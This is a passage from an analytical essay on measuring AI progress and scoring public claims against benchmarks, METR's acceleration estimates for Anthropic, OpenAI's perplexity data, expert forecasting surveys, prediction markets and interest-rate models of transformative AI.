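The 1.9 in the table comes from an investigation by METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses of the data produced estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

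Part of the rise may be a single jump. During this period Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous ones. A larger model raises the score once, whereas faster research keeps raising it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that one jump with no change of pace could explain the results from the public models alone, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one. For a forecast of the next year, it matters little whether the multiple is 1.63 or 1.9. The cause of the acceleration matters much more, because acceleration produced by AI itself could lead to further acceleration.

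METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation: Anthropic may simply have got large-scale reinforcement learning to work a year after OpenAI did. The industry's best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, only OpenAI had accelerated then. Anthropic accelerated by about as much in late 2025, so each company has doubled its pace once. If AI agents had added a second doubling to the first, the best score would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

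The other companies' figures fit this reading fairly well. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet METR has found no break in the ECI in early 2026 to match the break in OpenAI's perplexity. Google DeepMind, whose AI writes most of its code, reports steady progress. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025, though it attributes most of the current pace to AI.

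The public evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster is much better than the public evidence about why. METR's staff saw internal data that bear on the cause, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For outsiders, the 80% is therefore an expert judgment and deserves the trust they would give other expert judgments.

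### OpenAI's perplexity

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes data OpenAI published on 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, equivalent to yearly falls in perplexity of about 2% and 14%. The sevenfold ratio depends on where one draws the trend lines. METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

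Models that suddenly got much better at prediction did not make a similar jump on the ECI or on METR's own capability index. To explain this, three METR researchers proposed in a December 5 research note, summarized by Techkoll, that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before answering. The benchmarks behind the ECI allow this, while perplexity tests the base model without it. The balance between these two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

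Suppose OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of long reasoning, and its gains in 2026 mostly from better base models. Its ECI scores could then climb in a fairly straight line while its log-perplexity stayed almost flat for two years and then dropped. Kaplan's experience at Anthropic supports the first half of this, since he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss. The METR note is only a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, but it explains how both measurements could be correct.

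It does not explain why the base models improved so abruptly. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had spare computing power for further quick increases. If so, the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. Techkoll's report on Anthropic gives the idea some support. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss reportedly kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and since then Anthropic's decline has sped up less clearly than OpenAI's. However, the two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

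### Benchmark horizons and real work

The widest disagreement is between benchmarks and the companies' records of real work. Naam used a model's ECI score to predict its METR time horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task it should succeed at 80% of the time. He then compared this with the length of task at which OpenAI's and Google's agents succeed 80% of the time inside those companies. With the models matched, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, an influential scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were even larger, at 111 and 114.

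Naam also compared the internal figures with the best model from any developer on September 1. That model's predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

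A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar answer. Two points are enough to fit METR's curve, so the calculation uses the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, treating them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

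The 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes. But at 50% success the horizon doubled about every five months, in line with METR's benchmark trend, so much of the growing gap seems to come from choosing an 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. These figures are crude, because a curve through two points fits them exactly and so gives no estimate of error, and because 16 minutes is far below the shortest task used in the fit.

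One of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. METR's November tests suggest that his conversion does overestimate time horizons. They put the 50% horizon of the best public models at no more than about a working week. METR's 80% horizons have typically been a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which implies an 80% horizon of at most about eight hours, compared with 26.7 hours from Naam's conversion. The new tasks are harder than the old ones, which may explain some of the difference, but the conversion could easily be too high by a factor of three.

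Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain why the ratios rise from 33 and 41 to 133 and 177 when Naam uses the best model from any developer, but not the original 33 and 41, which compare each company's records with the scores of matching models. Naam would have liked to include Anthropic, but the company has not published comparable data.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR mostly uses tasks that at least one human has completed. A researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot be done, such as finding a bug that isn't there, and these failures lower the success rate at every task length. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to them. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the same two-point calculation for the rest would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. That alone would cut Naam's ratio for OpenAI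 from 33 to about 12. If his conversion is also three times too high, the ratio would fall to about four.

Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks, so a fifth is only a guess. Some gap would probably remain after any reasonable correction, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, while a request from a colleague often assumes knowledge that the agent doesn't have. OpenAI also counts a task as unaided only if no human stepped in, and its researchers complained in interviews about their agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

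Selection can also push the internal figures up or down. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will hand over more of that work, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Or researchers may respond to better agents by giving them harder problems, which would hide real progress. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so two-to-four-hour tasks in October may not be the same kind as those in March. A fixed benchmark is better in this respect because its tasks stay the same.

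### Which claims each measure can score

The ECI is a fair standard for the claim that AI has stopped improving, because it covers many benchmarks and every major developer. The claim is false, since even the sceptical readings of the 2026 data show the score rising at least as fast as in 2025. The ECI is a poor standard for claims about a particular job, because few jobs consist of answering benchmark questions.

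Perplexity can be used to score almost no public claims about AI except the argument, common in 2025, that training larger base models no longer brings worthwhile gains. OpenAI's figures for 2026 are strong evidence against that argument. They don't show that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster, and people are right to doubt that it is.

The Remote Labor Index is the closest match for the claim that AI cannot do real paid work. The statement "AI agents fail at almost all freelance projects" was true in October 2025 but false by November 2026. Agents still failed at most projects then, though that won't last if progress continues. Researchers who surveyed people about this in the spring and scored the answers in the winter would mark respondents down for an opinion that was correct when they gave it.

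Many people's doubts about AI concern its reliability. Someone who says that you can't leave AI alone with an afternoon's work will look badly out of date next to a 50% horizon of a working week, which means that AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person a week. But OpenAI's own records largely support her, since its agents failed at, or needed help with, more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Her claim and OpenAI's can both be true, because AI may be able to do a task without doing it dependably. A fair survey question would have to specify a success rate, and few surveys do.

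Claims that AI is now building itself are the hardest to score with these data. Reported activity is high and rising. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, after an elevenfold increase. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's estimate of the share of AI research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude supplied some of the ratings. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating such figures as progress. He argues that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process, and that none of these guarantees faster progress. He says software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code ship somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is still unclear.

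Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's findings much more seriously than Narayanan takes Anthropic's chart, but she also distinguishes activity from progress. She estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by perhaps ten times, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use.

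Even accounts from the same company can differ. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

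## The median of experts and forecasters

When capability measures conflict, journalists and policymakers often turn to experts, who can weigh the measures against one another and add what they know about research, business and politics. A survey reduces several hundred opinions to one number. That number depends on whom the organizers invite, who answers, and how the organizers word the question and combine the answers. Some of these factors can shift it by decades.

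### Who answers

To recruit LEAP's experts, the institute listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, contributors to major AI models and staff at influential policy organizations. Murphy and colleagues report that 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for the policy list and 3.5% for the industry list. Other experts joined after a colleague recommended them. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy, which probably does little to attract senior engineers at AI companies.

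About 28% of the people who answered had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute used a broad definition of these ties that counts anyone who works on AI safety. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The institute corrects for both differences by weighting the answers, so that each lab employee counts about twice and each person with ties to effective altruism counts less than half.

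The weighting did not change the main results, which is reassuring, but weights can correct only for recorded traits. If the lab employees with the most inside knowledge are too busy to answer, or their employers discourage them from answering, giving other respondents more weight does not supply the missing knowledge.

Other expert panels have similar problems. Only nine of the 272 specialists in AI risk in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) worked at a frontier AI company. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, says that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

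The gap between public and expert views of AI can depend on which experts are surveyed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public took a favorable view of AI's long-term impact, a gap of 23 points. It compares these figures with a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56% of experts and 17% of the public were favorable, a gap of 39 points.

### From many answers to one

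LEAP usually reports the median, which a few people with extreme views hardly affect. A different panelist may be in the middle on every question, so "the median expert" is not a particular person. When people divide 100% among several possibilities, the institute reports averages instead, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers several times, asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgment. Suppose three people put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The median is 20% and the mean is 40%, so the choice between them can double the "expert" probability.

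A median also conceals how unsure the experts are, which has two parts. Each expert is uncertain, and the experts disagree with one another. For questions on which people give a range, the institute fits a distribution to each person's answers, pools the distributions and splits the variance of the result:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance of people's mean forecasts

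The median expert forecast is that people will use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030. The pooled distribution of forecasts has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or a variance of 484. Experts' individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of that variance and disagreement between them for 47%, which correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. Across all such questions, the split is close to half and half. Reporting only the range of expert medians therefore leaves out about half of the variance.

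The public's median on the same question was 10%, a little over half the experts' figure but still within the middle half of expert answers, which ran from 9% to 30%. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts and found that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. But the two groups' answers typically overlap so much that a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

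A median can also fall between two camps. In 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which only one had been solved. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less. A person who answered 30% would have looked far too pessimistic against the median, even though a quarter of the experts gave that answer or a lower one. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If so, the more confident camp was closer to the truth than the median was.

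### A standard that moved in nine months

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. The institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and compared the answers of people who took part both times.

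| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public moved in the same direction as the experts, but the gap between them grew from 0.68 of a level to 0.81. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. In nine months, the superforecasters' answer moved by more than the entire 2025 gap between them and the public. If their 2026 answer is right, their 2025 answer was 0.39 of a level too low and the public's was 0.71 too low.

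Some individuals changed their answers more than these averages suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of that movement is probably noise, since few people would give exactly the same distribution twice even if nothing had happened in between. But the most popular answers changed too. In 2025, 38% of superforecasters gave their highest probability to "technology of the decade", more than chose any other level. In 2026, the most popular level was "technology of the century", with 43%. Among experts, the share who favored "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

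A standard can move and still be a good one, because good forecasters change their minds when they get new evidence, and AI systems improved a great deal in those nine months. But a forecaster who expects new evidence to raise her estimate should raise it now. If experts keep revising in one direction, their earlier medians were probably too cautious, and a layperson whose estimate was further in that direction may have been more accurate.

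*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates in surveys of AI researchers. But the shift has not been steady. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, notes that two well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then brought them forward again in early 2026. Someone who assumed that expert dates would always get earlier would have been wrong for most of 2025.

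Comparisons between the public and experts should at least use answers from the same month. Someone who adopted the experts' 2025 forecasts would have looked out of date by spring 2026, despite having followed the advice to trust experts.

The eighth wave's AGI dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts and superforecasters both considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a 50% chance by around 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians that may belong to different people. Scoring a member of the public who says 2057 against the headline date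 of 2050 would make them look seven years too late, even though they agree almost exactly with the experts.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The best-known example of sensitivity to wording comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Some participants were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close.

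The experts' forecast depends on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. Someone who expects machines to overtake human workers in 2080 is 33 years too late when scored against the first forecast and 36 years too early against the second.

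The paper offers several possible explanations for the gap but doesn't settle on one. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on particular jobs, and thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver may make full automation seem harder. People may also have taken "occupations" to include physical work, or assumed that employers would have to replace their workers, although the question asked only whether machines could do the job. Some of these explanations mean that the two groups were answering different questions, so the 69-year gap need not be entirely irrational, but a survey with only one wording could not have revealed the problem.

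A later round, in December 2024, surveyed over 1,000 researchers. Todd notes that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, 28 years after AI seems to have done it. Even a carefully worded question will get inaccurate forecasts if experts misjudge the speed of progress.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an experiment from an earlier study by the institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Connacher Murphy, who works on the panel, replied that the gap mainly reflects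 the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That is a fair point, and it suggests survey medians are more trustworthy for events with a substantial chance of happening than for very unlikely catastrophes.

### The "slow" scenario

Bouchard mainly criticized the wording of LEAP's question about "rapid progress", which described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and gave no option for progress that stalls. She objected that even the slow scenario includes a great deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced human eight hours, write literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student, and produce a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

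Bouchard fears that this anchors people. If even the least ambitious option includes robots in the kitchen, respondents may take that much progress for granted and adjust their answers upward. As evidence that this option is already ambitious, she notes that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a general household robot until mid-2032.

Murphy, speaking for himself, answered that respondents were asked for the best match, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. He said that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question and perhaps lowered the quality of the answers. He also said that LEAP should be judged as a collection of questions, many of which allow for very little progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. He accepted that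 the report should have mentioned the "best match" wording with the results, and said that the institute was testing for framing effects. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that the answers didn't look as if people had thought the slow scenario was hard to reach. Bouchard replied that measuring a framing effect requires trying a second wording, as the AI Impacts survey shows.

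She is right about that, and the "best match" defense doesn't fully resolve her objection, because an option can influence people even when they understand the instructions. But part of her view of the scenario itself has held up poorly. In a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, she guessed that the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 was well below 0.1%. The best models now succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take people about a working week, so the coding part of the scenario looks modest, though the household robots still look hard to achieve.

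Later waves used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In the tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference of 1.15 million doesn't measure the total effect of AI progress, because AI also progresses a lot in the slow scenario.

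### Whose expertise counts

Many questions about AI span several fields. The number of work hours that involve AI in 2030 will depend on what the systems can do, which computer scientists know best, and on how quickly firms reorganize, which economists study. It will also depend on prices, regulation and what workers will accept. Nobody is an expert on all of these, so LEAP gives computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists equal weight, which is sensible but arbitrary.

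The weights have hardly mattered in practice, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups, few of them statistically significant. This seems to contradict the popular idea that economists are skeptical about AI and AI workers are enthusiastic. But with about 70 to 120 people in each group and so much disagreement within each, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The four groups' agreement also shouldn't be counted as four independent confirmations, because they read much of the same news and look at the same charts.

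Skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some forecasters earned their reputations by predicting AI capabilities, often by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic charts, and that their record on politics, geopolitics and culture is worse. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political ones mostly did not. A panel's median date for a coding milestone might therefore deserve more trust than its median forecast for employment.

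Self-selection can produce a far earlier date than the dates reported by LEAP and AI Impacts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an online survey, open to anyone, in which the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. People who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely. That may make them better informed, but they may follow it because they already expect it to transform the world soon.

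The same difficulty is greater for the leaders of AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI might come in five to ten years, perhaps at the lower end. Even the end of his range, 2035, is four years before the date to which the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance, though their definitions differ.

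These leaders see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. But they also need to attract investors and recruits, which is easier if the technology seems about to change everything. Their optimism may be sincere and still result from selection, because people who expected AI to stay weak would probably not have founded these companies. Outsiders have motives too. A researcher who has argued for years that current methods will fail has a reputation to protect, and a safety researcher's work matters more if powerful systems are close.

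LEAP's industry members forecast much the same as everyone else, which shows that working in the industry doesn't by itself lead people to share their bosses' timelines. But LEAP can't tell us whether those timelines reflect bias or knowledge that the panel lacks, because only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and those who answered may not be typical of their colleagues.

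Assessments of past AI predictions seem to disagree. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled high-profile predictions as correct, while Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Both can be right if the leaders mostly predicted the right events but expected them too soon. For example, the ledger lists Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code as a miss, yet by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. Scoring predictions only by whether they met their deadlines would penalize this one as heavily as a prediction of something that never happens.

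## Prediction markets and financial prices

Markets reward people for acting on what they know. Traders can profit by trading against a mistaken price and lose money when they are wrong, while people who answer a survey about AI risk little by being wrong. Anyone can also look up a market price without recruiting a panel.

### A contract that pays a dollar

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and a trader puts the chance of the event at 55%. She expects to make 15 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People who put the chance below 40% sell. People usually read the price at which the two sides balance as the probability of the event.

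That reading depends on several assumptions. Traders with more money have more influence on the price. In a standard model of cautious bettors, where each maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If someone with $9,000 believes 20% and someone with $1,000 believes 70%, the price is 25 cents. The reading also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. That assumption fails for human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

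Trading must also be cheap. On November 4, 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put the chance of a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion at 65.5%. Buying "yes" cost 68.3 cents and buying "no" cost 37.3 cents, so "no" was worth buying only for people who put the chance below 62.7%. People whose estimates fell between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade, and 65.5% was the midpoint of that range.

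Even so, prices on these sites are hard to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed ForecastBench, a contest in which forecasters, mostly AI systems, answer questions taken partly from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it, though superforecasters came close to doing so, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on 57 questions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, who saw a price ten days older than the one they had to beat. More importantly, half the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and accuracy on nearly settled events is weak evidence that a market can price questions about AGI well.

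### Money locked up for years

A distant event creates another problem. Suppose a trader gives a 60% chance to something ten years away and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The most she should pay for the contract is

0.60 / 1.05^10 = 0.60 / 1.63 ≈ 0.37

Someone who took 37 cents as her probability would think she doubted an event that she considers likely.

Multiplying the price by 1.63 does not reliably fix this, because people who bet against the event have to lock up money too. The same trader gives a 40% chance to the event not happening, so she would pay at most 25 cents for "no", which is equivalent to selling "yes" for at least 75 cents. At any price between 37 and 75 cents, she would not trade. If everyone agreed with her, the price could stay anywhere in that range.

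Few people would trade in such a market. If one person puts the probability at a and another puts it at b, the first would pay at most a/1.63 for "yes" and the second at most (1 − b)/1.63 for "no". Together they must put up the full dollar that the winner will receive, so they would bet only if a exceeds b by at least 0.63, or 63 percentage points. An exchange can reduce this distortion by paying interest on the money it holds.

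Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Metaculus and Manifold do not. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, so a ten-year forecast there isn't discounted for tying up money, but much of the incentive to research the answer is also gone. Manifold's users bet play money, which they might still prefer to put into a bet that resolves next week.

### What the AGI contracts pay for

Kalshi's AGI contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has achieved AGI. The table shows prices on April 3, 2026, taken from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the site of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare. The last column applies the reasoning above to a trader who could earn 5% elsewhere, ignoring fees and any interest on the stake.

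| Deadline | Price | Beliefs at which she would not trade |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15 cents | 12% to 16% |
| Before 2028 | 26 cents | 19% to 28% |
| Before 2030 | 44 cents | 33% to 53% |

Discounting has little effect on the price for the nearest deadline but matters a good deal for 2030. The larger problem is that these prices track whether OpenAI will announce AGI. OpenAI could announce it when most researchers disagree, or build something others would call AGI and give it another name. A member of the public who gives a 20% chance to AGI before 2030 may have a stricter definition than the one OpenAI would use in an announcement.

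Few people are betting on such questions. Polymarket's similar contract for the end of 2026 had attracted $78,000 in trades from 504 traders by June 11, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*. A market on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had drawn $1.82 million. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million, and that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Insider bets can make a price more accurate, but they also give outsiders a reason not to bet.

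The definition of advanced AI can move a forecast by decades. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes two Metaculus questions. In one, over 1,900 forecasters predict when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Their median date moved later around 13 of the 30 major model releases in the study and earlier around the other 17. The other question is whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, and the forecast has stayed above 95% since the fall of 2023. LEAP's experts, by contrast, gave roughly a 20% chance that a panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

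The Metaculus crowd is probably more optimistic than LEAP's experts, but the two groups are also forecasting very different events. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 is far too cautious by Metaculus's standard and far too bold by LEAP's. A researcher would have to find out which event she had in mind before scoring her.

### Interest rates and explosive growth

Bond markets don't have these volume problems, since investors have trillions of dollars at stake, but nobody designed them to forecast AI. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed inferring a forecast from real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation). They argued that long-term real rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Those rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

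The argument is that people who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill them by 2040 also have little reason to save. Both expectations therefore push interest rates up, but they would push share prices in different directions.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

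r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction. σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between periods. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Actual rates are far below that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that markets do not expect 30% growth in the next decade or two "with any strong degree of confidence". He also accepted that one could not easily use interest rates to distinguish 5% growth from the current 2% or 3%.

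His qualification about confidence matters a lot. Suppose growth stays at 1% for 20 years and then might jump to 30% for the next ten. With the same ρ and σ, the 30-year real rate depends on the chance of the jump as follows.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The interest rate barely moves until the jump in growth is very likely, because a bond is worth most to its owner if she does not become rich, so its price depends mostly on the future with ordinary growth. On these assumptions, a rate of 2.75% is consistent with about a one-in-five chance of explosive growth. But if ordinary growth were 2%, the rate would be 3% even with no chance of explosive growth, so a rate of 2.75% would be too low to fit any chance of it. The interest-rate argument is therefore good evidence against near-certainty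 of explosive growth by the 2040s, but it is little help in telling a 2% chance from a 20% chance.

Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates, using professional forecasts for up to 89 countries. When expected growth over ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, 30% growth would still add around 15 points. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in rates, and 30% growth is far outside the ordinary range in which the relationship was measured.

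Other economists dispute even the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain nothing, or lose their wages, so they want to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an earlier model in which households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which drives rates up.

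The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth it brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that if AI brings desirable new goods, such as a cure for aging, people may value an extra dollar in 2040 as much as they do now and keep saving for it. People who fear extinction might not spend their savings either, since some might plan for survival because it is the only case in which their plans matter.

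### Bond yields around model releases

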